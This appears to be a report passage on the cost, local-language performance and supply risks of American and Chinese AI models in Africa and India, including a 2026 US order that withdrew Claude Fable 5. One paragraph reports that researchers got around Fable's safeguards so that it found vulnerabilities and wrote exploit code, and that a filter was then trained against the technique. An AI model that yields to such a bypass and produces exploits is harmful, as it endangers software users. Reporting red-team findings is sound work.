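Suppose a Kenyan county sets up a service that answers a million questions a month in Swahili. Each request contains 300 words, made up of the resident's question, some instructions and a passage from an official leaflet. Each answer is 100 words long. The monthly bill is:

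questions × words × tokens per word × price per token

The county works this out once for input and once for output, then adds the two. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb for English that comes to about 1.3 tokens per word. For Swahili, 2.5 is an assumption, not a measurement. With GPT-6.2 Sol, the calculation is:

- Input: 1,000,000 × 300 × 2.5 × $0.000002 = $1,500
- Output: 1,000,000 × 100 × 2.5 × $0.00001 = $2,500

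The total is $4,000 a month. The same number of English words would cost about $2,100. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Swahili service would cost $990 a month if every question came off-peak and $1,980 if all came at peak times.

That saving depends on the two tokenizers splitting Swahili into similar numbers of tokens. If DeepSeek's produced twice as many as OpenAI's, the peak-time bill would rise to $3,960, erasing nearly all of the saving despite the much lower price per token. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning before every answer would add $5,000 to the bill with Sol and $990 to $1,980 with V4 Pro. But these companies charge much less for text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as the instructions, so a well-designed service would pay less for input than estimated here.

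### When a rented server becomes cheaper

The county could instead rent servers and run a small open-weight model, such as the 14-billion-weight version of Sunflower. Suppose a suitable chip rents for $2.50 an hour and the county uses two, so the service keeps running if one fails. That costs $3,600 for a 30-day month. A part-time engineer at $2,400 a month brings the monthly total to $6,000. The rent and the salary are assumptions, and both vary a lot from place to place.

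| Model through an API | Bill for a million questions | Monthly questions at which the servers become cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $16,000 | 375,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $4,000 | 1.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $990 to $1,980 | 3 to 6 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $330 to $660 | 9 to 18 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $200 | 30 million |

At a million questions a month, servers would save the county money only if it would otherwise use one of the more expensive models. The highest figures in the last column are probably too low, because two chips might not handle that many questions. With India's subsidised chips, which average ₹65 an hour, servers would become cheaper than Sol at just under 900,000 questions a month.

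The calculation also assumes that a small model gives good enough answers. To run V4 Flash itself, the county would need perhaps eight chips. Renting them would cost about $14,400 a month, while buying the same answers from DeepSeek would cost $330 to $660. DeepSeek can charge so little because it shares its machines among many customers, while the county's would sit idle for much of the night. Free weights therefore don't often make self-hosting the cheapest option, and organisations that choose it usually need another reason, such as keeping residents' questions on their own machines.

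### The JibuDocs figures

Sentai Simons, co-founder of the Kenyan firm JibuDocs, told Xinhua that he had tailored the firm's AI tool with about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. He said that using Claude would have cost more than $1 million.

The report doesn't say which Claude model he had in mind, how long the files are, or what period the estimate covers. A rough calculation can still test it. Suppose each file contains 10,000 tokens, or about 15 typed pages of English, the main language of Kenya's courts, and the model reads it once and writes a 500-token summary. Reading a million files would then cost:

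| Model, at autumn 2026 prices | Cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $125,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $25,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $7,590 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, at the half-price rate for non-urgent work | $6,250 |

Anthropic's most expensive model on this list would have to read every file eight times to cost $1 million. The estimate could be right if the files are much longer, if the model has to read them as scanned images (which can take several times as many tokens), or if Simons included years of customers' searches. But in that last case, the $25,000 for building and maintaining the tool leaves out the searches that make Claude look so expensive.

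The two figures therefore probably don't cover the same work. Simons very likely did save money, but if he compared V4 Pro with Sonnet or Fable, the price gap for a single reading would be three to sixteen times, not forty. He also had a reason other than price to choose open weights. He says in Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) that his team uses both DeepSeek and Qwen, and values being able to train them further on a company's own data.

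### Dollars, cards and electricity

Some customers can afford an API but have trouble paying for it. Anthropic bills in dollars and takes major credit cards from standard accounts, while large companies can arrange invoices. DeepSeek also lists its prices in dollars and deducts fees from a prepaid balance. In 2022, several Nigerian banks cut the limit on foreign spending with naira cards to $20 a month, and some then stopped these payments altogether. The banks began allowing them again in 2025.

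Exchange rates can matter more than changes in list price. The naira fell from about 460 to the dollar in mid-2023 to about 1,535 at the end of 2024. A $4,000 monthly bill would have risen from about 1.8 million naira to 6.1 million. A weaker naira affects American and Chinese APIs equally, but gives firms that earn naira a stronger reason to pick whichever is cheapest.

*Cassava Brings Nvidia's Open AI Models to Businesses Across Africa* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Cassava Technologies, an African data-centre and network company, now sells API access to open models from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Its customers may avoid the card problem if Cassava invoices in local currency, though the company still has to buy its chips in dollars.

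Firms that own their servers also pay for power. A machine that draws two kilowatts around the clock uses 1,440 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs nearly $300 at 20 cents each. Cooling and, where the grid often fails, a generator add to this. Michael Michie, who runs the Kenyan start-up EverseTech, told Xinhua that most of his clients choose Chinese models, partly because Kenya has few suitable chips and these models need less computing. He also said the models use fewer tokens for some tasks, but gave no measurements.

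### Who sees the price

The main objection to explaining the Global South's choices by cost is that most users never pay. Wang and Siler-Evans raise this objection to their own finding, because free versions of chatbots hide price differences from the public. In July 2026, OpenAI charged developers $12 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Terra, but people with free accounts could use it in ChatGPT Work. DeepSeek's free chatbot has no price advantage over a rival that is also free.

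A Chinese subscription may cost more than an American one. Kimi's cheapest monthly plan is $19, while ChatGPT Go costs a little under $5 a month in India after the free year ends.

Developers can also use several of Google's Gemini Flash models for free through an API, within limits, but Google may use what they send to improve its products. The free service therefore suits a student building a first app better than a hospital handling patients' records.

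There is better evidence that price matters to developers who pay. The New York Times, as quoted by Human Progress, reports that thousands of African developers have turned to Chinese models in the past year, as people look for the best system at the lowest cost. Its analysis, also cited by Xinhua, found that Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from under 25% to about half in a year. OpenRouter's customers switch models readily and are probably more sensitive to cost than most developers.

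Even then, how much the price matters depends on the volume of work. At 10,000 questions a month, the Swahili service would cost $40 with Sol and $10 to $20 with V4 Pro, and the saving would hardly pay for an engineer to spend an hour testing the second model. At ten million questions a month, the saving would be $20,000 to $30,000, enough to hire several engineers in Nairobi.

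## Which countries' models work best in local languages?

American closed models lead in most of the African and Indian languages for which researchers have published comparisons, and Google's Gemini is usually strongest where there is little text online. Among open-weight models, Google's Gemma handles these languages better than Alibaba's Qwen when both are used as released, but Qwen has done better in African languages after further training. The best models now answer exam questions almost as well in Hindi or Swahili as in English, but they are still much weaker in Wolof or Konkani.

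### Why models are weaker in some languages

The main reason is a shortage of text. FineWeb, a widely used collection of English web pages, has more than 14 trillion words, while its multilingual counterpart has about 11 billion words of Hindi, less than a thousandth as many, according to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by Nvidia and the Indian research centre AI4Bharat. All African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in the multilingual collection, compared with 13% for Russian (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, 2026). Text is also divided very unevenly among African languages. For *AfriqueLLM* (2026), Yu, Xu and colleagues combined three public collections and found 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 258 million of Yoruba and 92 million of Tswana.

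Much of the available text is also low quality. Yu and colleagues gathered about a billion pairs of translated sentences, scored them with software and kept 4 million. Web text in small languages covers few subjects. When the team trained a Gemma model further on web text alone, its translations improved, but its score on general-knowledge questions fell from 48.2 to 46.7. Adding computer code, mathematics and machine-translated articles on subjects such as health and history reversed the drop.

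Post-training adds to the problem, because most of the examples that show a model how to answer are in English or, for Chinese developers, Chinese. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of about 234,000 pairs of better and worse answers, of which about 98% were in English and none were in Wolof. A model can therefore understand a question in a small language and still answer it clumsily, or in the wrong language.

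### Languages listed and quality measured

Alibaba lists 119 languages for Qwen 3 and 201 for Qwen 3.5. Wang and Siler-Evans found that American models used to support more languages than Chinese ones, but that Chinese developers have largely closed the gap. Their finding is about the number of supported languages, not how well the models handle them.

Swahili is on Qwen 3's list of supported languages, but in Yu and colleagues' tests, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 scored lower in Swahili than the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, by 58.7 to 66.8, despite scoring higher in English, by 83.4 to 76.9. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 models and found support for only 41 of the continent's roughly 2,000 languages.

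### Closed models

The most common multilingual test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that professional translators have put into 14 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists Claude's score in each language as a percentage of its English score. In an earlier version of the page, the best Claude model reached 80.3% in Yoruba and 91.1% in Swahili. By mid-2026, the best figures were 98.5% for Yoruba, 99.2% for Swahili and 99.4% for Hindi. Cheaper models have also improved, with the lowest Yoruba score in the table rising from 52.7% to 87.0%.

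These are a company's results for its own models, but American models also rank first in outside tests. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language* uses a shorter version of the exam in 16 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. In mid-2026, its top five models were all from Google and Anthropic, with average scores of 91% to 93%. The top five alone don't show how far behind the best Chinese and European models were.

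Multiple-choice tests make models look better than they are, because picking an answer is easier than writing one. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) tested translating science texts between English and six African languages. Gemini 3.1 averaged about 63 when translating into English and 48 when translating from English. Scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but other tests also show this weakness in writing.

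Few tests of African languages include a European model. Lecorvé and colleagues at Orange, the French telecom company, ran one that does. They compared models on 63 tasks, 35 of them involving Wolof, which 23 million people speak, mostly in Senegal. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and the maximum is 1.

| Closed model | Understanding English | Understanding Wolof | Writing English | Writing Wolof |
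|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Medium 3 (Mistral) | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

Mistral's model was not far behind Claude in English but could barely write Wolof. The English and Wolof scores come from different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. Orange used a Gemini model to mark the longer Wolof answers, which might have favoured Google, although native speakers accepted 95% of the marks they checked. All four models date from 2025, and Orange tested no large Chinese model.

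*IndicParam* (2025) compared American and Chinese models in Indian languages with very little text online, such as Dogri, Bodo and Konkani. Gemini 2.5 averaged 59.2%, GPT-5 45.1% and DeepSeek 3.2 43.7%. At least in these languages, Google's lead does not extend to American companies in general, since DeepSeek's open-weight model scored nearly as high as OpenAI's best.

### Open-weight models in Indian languages

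Developers who need to adapt a model can't use Gemini or Claude, so they have to choose among open models such as Gemma and Qwen. In October 2026, Nvidia and AI4Bharat published results for ten open-weight models, including these five.

| Model | Indian exam questions | Facts about India, asked in English | The same facts, in Indian languages | Translation from English | Fluency in conversation |
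|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 87.6 | 65.4 | 61.8 | 49.7 | 80.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 87.2 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 46.8 | 65.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B (Nvidia) | 90.1 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 43.0 | 49.5 |
| Sarvam 105B (Sarvam AI) | 84.4 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 47.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B (Alibaba) | 78.7 | 44.1 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 31.9 |

The exam questions come from MILU-1.5, a corrected version of a test built from real Indian exams. The factual questions come from *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate them into 19 languages. Every model scored lower on facts about India when asked in an Indian language, by three or four points for Gemma and Muse and by ten for Qwen. India's own Sarvam model was as fluent as Gemma but got fewer facts right.

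The comparison is unfair to Alibaba, because Qwen 3 came out in 2025 and the company has since released better models. Nvidia and AI4Bharat tested a newer one, Qwen 3.6, on translation only. It scored 44.2 to Gemma 4's 49.6 across twelve larger Indian languages, and 18.6 to Gemma 4's 29.9 across six smaller ones. Two much smaller models built for translation beat both. One, Sarvam-Translate, has 4 billion weights and is an adapted Gemma.

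Differences of a few points mean little. To produce MILU-1.5, Nvidia and AI4Bharat had to delete more than 3,500 faulty questions, some of which referred to missing charts. They also used AI to translate English tests into Indian languages. Native speakers checked a fifth of the translations that had passed automatic checks and found only 73% valid. The overall figure for Tamil was 47%. Their corrections went into the final tests, but they didn't review the rest of the translations that had passed. A Gemini model marked the fluency test, so Google's lead there deserves some caution. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Indian developers have not agreed on a common test, so their own announcements don't settle which models work best.

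### Open-weight models in African languages

Open-weight models have long trailed closed ones in African languages. Azime and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0 on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 of these languages, compared with 81.0 in English. The largest Gemma 3 model scored nearly as high in English, at 79.5, but only 52.6 in the African languages.

Yu and colleagues used the same seven tasks to test which open-weight model is best to adapt. They trained six models further on the same 26 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages. Three of the tasks come from *IrokoBench*, a human-translated test of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge.

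| Base model | As released | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 31.5 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 |

Gemma was the best model as released, but Qwen was the best after further training, though Gemma kept a small lead in translation. The team thinks Qwen improved more because it started with stronger general abilities, especially in mathematics, and training let it use them in the new languages. This fits Sunbird's experience in Uganda, where the developer preferred Qwen even though Qwen and Gemma were about equally poor before adaptation.

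Both companies have since released better models. The 4-billion-weight Qwen 3.5 scored 46.0 as released, already above the Gemma 3 model of the same size. Nobody has yet published the same experiment with Gemma 4, so Qwen's advantage may not last.

### How further training adds a language

Further training works the same way as the original training, but on text in the new language. The model keeps most of what it learned from English or Chinese, so it needs far less text than a new model would. But the benefit hardly spreads to other languages. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 on 20 African languages, its average score in five others, including Luganda and Wolof, stayed at about 32. After they added those five to the training text, it rose to 48.6.

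At Orange, Lecorvé and colleagues found only 13 million tokens of ordinary Wolof text, too little for the approach Yu's team took, so they instead fine-tuned Qwen 3 on 446,000 examples of requests and answers. Some were pairs of French and Wolof sentences, but most of the text came from public collections of instructions and conversations that the team had run through Google Translate. Two native speakers rated 50 of the translated sentences and gave them 4.59 out of 5 for meaning.

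The team then trained the larger models on the mostly English answer pairs to improve their general behaviour. Finally, it averaged the new weights with the original ones, which helps a model keep its old skills. All this ran on one machine with one or two high-end chips.

The 14-billion-weight model's score for understanding Wolof rose from 0.10 to 0.36, and its score for writing it rose from 0.00 to 0.31. It now scored higher than GPT-5 in writing and a little lower in understanding. Its English and French also improved slightly. But its score for using other software, such as looking up a customer's account, fell from 0.70 to 0.35, mainly because it kept trying to use the software when the user hadn't asked it to. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, gained some Wolof but lost several other skills.

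Twelve Wolof speakers also compared answers without knowing which model had produced them. The adapted 8-billion-parameter model won 57% of its comparisons, against 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14% for the original Qwen. It matched Gemini on the quality of the Wolof alone. The judges were Orange employees and the company is still testing the models in customer service, so it is too early to say how the models would handle real callers.

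### Speech

Many people who might use an AI service can't read easily, or have never learned to write the language they speak at home. A farmer who speaks Dholuo, for example, might prefer to ask a farming question aloud. Open-weight models are furthest behind in speech. In a test of spoken questions in African languages, Google's Gemini identified the language 96% of the time, while two Qwen models did so 2% and 4% of the time, according to *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. When the open-weight models transcribed the speech, their word error rates ranged from 85% to over 100%. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100% if a model adds enough extra words.

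Fine-tuning also helps with speech recognition. *AfriVox* (2026) reports that training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni on three Nigerian languages cut word errors by up to 54%. If a model starts with 90 errors in every 100 words, that cut still leaves about 41, too many for a service that gives medical or legal advice. The study also found large differences in quality between African languages that a model officially supports. Developers who need only transcription can use a separate speech program, such as Sunbird's adapted versions of Whisper, and pass the text to any language model.

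### Does better language support bring more users?

Microsoft argues that AI use grows as models improve in local languages, and its main example is South Korea. On a test drawn from the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. The share of working-age Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second, the largest increase in any country Microsoft tracks. Microsoft expects similar growth elsewhere as models improve in neglected languages.

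But South Korea's government also set up a national AI committee that year and promoted AI in schools and public services. In April 2025, pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread across Korean social media and brought in millions of first-time users. Anyone could use ChatGPT to turn a family photo into one of these pictures, and doing so took very little written Korean.

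The timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of better Korean from that of the picture craze. Microsoft dates GPT-4o's release to all users to April 2025, the same month as the craze, although OpenAI had launched the model in May 2024. In the second half of 2025, use in the United Arab Emirates rose by 4.5 points, almost as much as in South Korea, and Microsoft credits the Emirati rise to years of government policy. Better Korean probably helped in South Korea, but it's impossible to tell how much from one country with three causes at work.

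The evidence from poorer countries is weaker still. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese chatbots gained most in developing countries and in those with close political and economic ties to China, so any effect of language is hard to separate from the effects of income and politics. Most people who use chatbots in Lagos or Dakar can probably write in English or French. Those who would gain most from chatbots that work well in Yoruba or Wolof are less likely to be online, so improvements in these languages may take years to increase the number of users.

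Language should therefore affect the choice of chatbot less for Hindi, Bengali or Swahili speakers, since the best American models work almost as well in those languages as in English, than for speakers of Wolof or Konkani, where Gemini has a clear lead. Gemma is the safer choice for developers who mainly need translation or can't afford much training. For those who can afford more training, Qwen has the better record in African languages. No published comparison cited here ranks a European model first in any African or Indian language. Orange, a French company, tried Mistral's models as well as Llama and Gemma before choosing Qwen for Wolof.

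## Can a foreign supplier or government cut off access?

A company can switch off a closed model within hours, and in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic do so. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but its users still rely on foreign companies for newer versions and chips, and often for the servers it runs on.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

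Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations that look for weaknesses in important software. Three days later, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to both. Export controls forbid companies to supply a technology to foreigners, or require a licence for it.

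According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive took effect immediately and covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both affected models for everyone, including Americans. Customers could still use its other models, such as the older Opus 4.8.

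The government had not released the order when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so the government's reasons are known mainly through Anthropic, which objected to them. The letter Anthropic received cited national security but gave no details. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which would mean the order withheld a capability that foreigners could already get from China.

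Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

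Access to Mythos returned more slowly. The government approved it for some American organisations on 26 June, but foreign members of Glasswing had to wait. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had previously obtained Mythos through Glasswing, according to Fortune (2026).

The direct damage was probably small, because no bank or hospital can have built much on a model that was three days old. But governments had now seen Washington use what *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) calls a "kill switch", and it had not needed a new law to do so. A similar order against a model that firms had used for a year would do far more harm.

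### How India and other countries responded

India's response is the best documented in the Global South, partly because India is Anthropic's second-largest market. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reports that the IT ministry wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in the country's critical software, and in July was still asking to join Glasswing. Meanwhile, the ministry began testing code with other models. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said these were 60–70% as capable as Mythos but did not explain how this was measured.

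Krishnan also raised the matter in Washington, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains that India joined in February 2026. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said afterwards, as quoted in Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*. In Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*, he says the Americans assured India they would not cut off technology once they had provided it. This is India's account of a conversation, not a published agreement. The assurance would not help with Mythos, which India never received. Krishnan wants at least three or four trusted suppliers for each important technology.

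Indian business leaders disagreed about what to do. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. Business Today (2026) reports that Pratyush Kumar, the head of Sarvam AI, warned against mistaking access for ownership. But according to Outlook Business, Nandan Nilekani of Infosys and N. Chandrasekaran of Tata are among those who would rather India build applications than compete with the most advanced models. All three men have a commercial interest in their position, since Sarvam sells Indian models and Infosys and Tata have partnerships with American developers.

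Gupta also reports that Indian companies were increasingly evaluating Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Gupta gives no numbers, and a company can evaluate a model without adopting it. Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian AI consultant, warned in the article that the US government might see widespread use of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal. A company that switches from an American model to a Chinese one to avoid a political risk may therefore take on a different one.

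Elsewhere, the response came mostly from commentators. A Filipino columnist argued in the Inquirer's *Why Claude Fable should have us thinking about AI Sovereignty* against turning to Chinese AI instead, given the Philippines' tensions with China. There is little sign that any African or Latin American government changed its policy because of the shutdown.

### New models that foreigners cannot get yet

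The US government can also limit a model before its release, in which case nobody loses a service they already use. In late June, while Fable was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. The government approved about 20 partners one by one for initial access, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI complied but objected to the process becoming "the long-term default". The model became available to the public in July.

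A delay of a few weeks in getting a new model hardly matters to a student or a shop that runs a customer-service chatbot. It matters more in computer security, where organisations with early access can find and repair their weaknesses while a bank in Lagos without it, for example, has to defend itself with an older model.

The rules for future American model releases are unclear. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that in October the administration still had not published its framework for reviewing models, and that outsiders did not know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ministry planning to build a service on the next American model therefore can't know when, or whether, it will be allowed to use that model.

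### Countries that American companies do not serve

Some countries have never had official access. OpenAI publishes separate lists of the places where it supports its API and ChatGPT, but doesn't list the places it excludes. Afghanistan is on both lists, but Cuba, Venezuela and Belarus have long been missing.

The restriction applies to developers as well as users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the company may block or suspend accounts for "accessing or offering access" from such places. A Mexican start-up with customers in Havana could therefore lose the account it also uses to serve customers in Mexico. Paying customers from a supported country may also have trouble logging in when they travel to an unsupported one.

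A supplier can restrict access based on a customer's ownership as well as its location. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. On its face, this policy would exclude Zong, a Pakistani mobile operator owned by China Mobile, even though Anthropic serves other customers in Pakistan.

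### The American chip rule of November 2026

Export controls on chips work more slowly, because a chip already in a data centre keeps running. The new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

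The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires sellers to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Sudan and Libya. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A data centre in Kenya, for example, would need one if it rented enough computing to a Chinese company. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) wrongly describes the rule as covering data centres located in the embargoed countries.

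The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with a parent company there, are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements.

The Wire China reports that YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, trained its own family of models, Ilmu, on a large cluster of Nvidia chips in Malaysia. YTL will now need a licence to expand that cluster. Under the exemption, Microsoft and Google can import the same chips for a data centre in the same city and only have to report them. Licences take time and the bureau can refuse them, so a Malaysian cloud company will find it harder than an American one to promise customers new capacity by a certain date. This gives a ministry choosing between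 them a new reason to pick the American company.

This effect is an inference from the exemption, and the bureau does not state it as a goal. The rule was two weeks old in early December, and its effect depends mostly on how quickly the bureau grants licences. The rule does not necessarily favour American models, since customers can run Qwen on an American cloud. No African or South Asian country is among the five, but the Commerce Secretary can add others. The bureau also threatens import restrictions, among other measures, against countries that tolerate evasion.

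Chinese chips are an alternative, but using them can be politically difficult. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips as its national model, but the government disowned the plan within two days. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) connects the retreat with American pressure. The Wire China quotes a Malaysian academic who thinks ministries there sometimes conflict because they don't talk to each other. The two explanations are compatible, and neither source establishes which mattered more.

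### What a downloaded model protects against

Once an organisation has downloaded a model, the developer can't raise its price, retire it or switch it off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control when they publish the weights, so export controls work only at certain chokepoints. A 14-billion-weight model takes up about 28 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Foong Chee Mun, the head of YTL's AI business, told The Wire China that open-source AI "is something that you can control."

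This protection requires having a copy of the model. A developer who uses DeepSeek's model only through an API loses access if the API closes, just as a Claude customer would. Even a developer with a copy needs chips to run it on. Lelapa AI in South Africa trained InkubaLM from scratch, yet it rents chips overseas and works "when Silicon Valley sleeps" to get time on them, according to ICTworks, a website on technology in developing countries.

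Cloud companies sometimes cut off customers abroad. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within about two weeks, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The dispute did not involve AI models, but an open-weight model running on Microsoft's servers could have gone offline in the same way.

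A downloaded model also doesn't update itself. If researchers find a security flaw in the software that runs it, the user has to install a fix that someone else, often abroad, has written. The model's knowledge stops at the end of its training. A Swahili farm-advice service can add this year's prices and leaflets to each question, but the model's ability to reason about them won't improve.

### Will Chinese companies keep publishing their models?

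Some Chinese developers have begun to hold back their models or charge for them. The Wire China reported in June 2026 that Alibaba's latest Qwen models were closed and available only by subscription. Alibaba still publishes the weights of some models. The British programmer Willison (2026) wrote in November about running a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8 on a laptop. Alibaba seems to reserve other models, probably its most capable, for paying customers. These restrictions have so far changed little for a team like Sunbird, which adapts models of 9 to 32 billion weights.

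Other companies publish the weights but attach conditions. MiniMax's new licence entitles the company to a share of the income from particularly profitable uses. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 under a licence that requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, according to Sharma. A Kenyan start-up would not have to negotiate one, but K3 needs so many chips that few organisations in the Global South could run it themselves. The rest would have to use a host, and Moonshot can set terms for the biggest hosts. American licences can be restrictive too, and Sharma notes that Meta's licence for Llama also has a commercial clause.

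The US government has threatened to restrict Chinese models. By early September, it was reportedly considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which would restrict American exports to the company, and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

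An Entity List designation would hardly affect a developer in Dhaka who had already downloaded K3. Making hosts liable could affect many more people, because African and Asian developers often run Chinese models on American clouds. It might also affect Hugging Face, an American company, depending on how the order defined hosting. Developers could then use download sites outside the United States, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, but developers without their own servers would also need a new cloud provider. Sharma doubts that a complete ban on downloads would be lawful in the United States, and points out that Congress has so far restricted only what the government buys.

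China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

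The Chinese draft does not restrict API access, which the American order against Fable cut off. Already published models, such as Qwen 3, would be unaffected. But Beijing could delay or refuse the release of a future model if the final list covers it, because even simplified licensing requires approval.

### Which of these risks have materialised?

| Risk | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
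| US government orders the withdrawal of a closed model | Happened once, for 19 days |
| US government delays foreign access to a new model | Happened with GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 |
| American companies refuse to serve a country | Long-standing in Cuba and Venezuela |
| US government refuses chips to firms in the five named countries | Possible since 19 November |
| Chinese developers close new models or tighten licences | Happened at Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot |
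| US government punishes Moonshot or hosts of Chinese models | Threatened |
| Chinese government blocks a new open-weight release | Possible under a draft rule |
| A developer or government disables a downloaded copy | Has not happened, and is not practical |

For most people in the Global South, the disruption so far has been mild. The American restrictions of 2026 applied to the newest models, and older ones from the same companies stayed available. People in countries that American companies don't serve are much worse off, but few countries seem to have been added to that group. The most serious risk is that Washington orders a company to withdraw every model from a country whose ministries and schools already depend on them. No government outside the existing sanctions has faced such an order, although the June order shows that it could happen overnight.

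### Are open weights a form of insurance?

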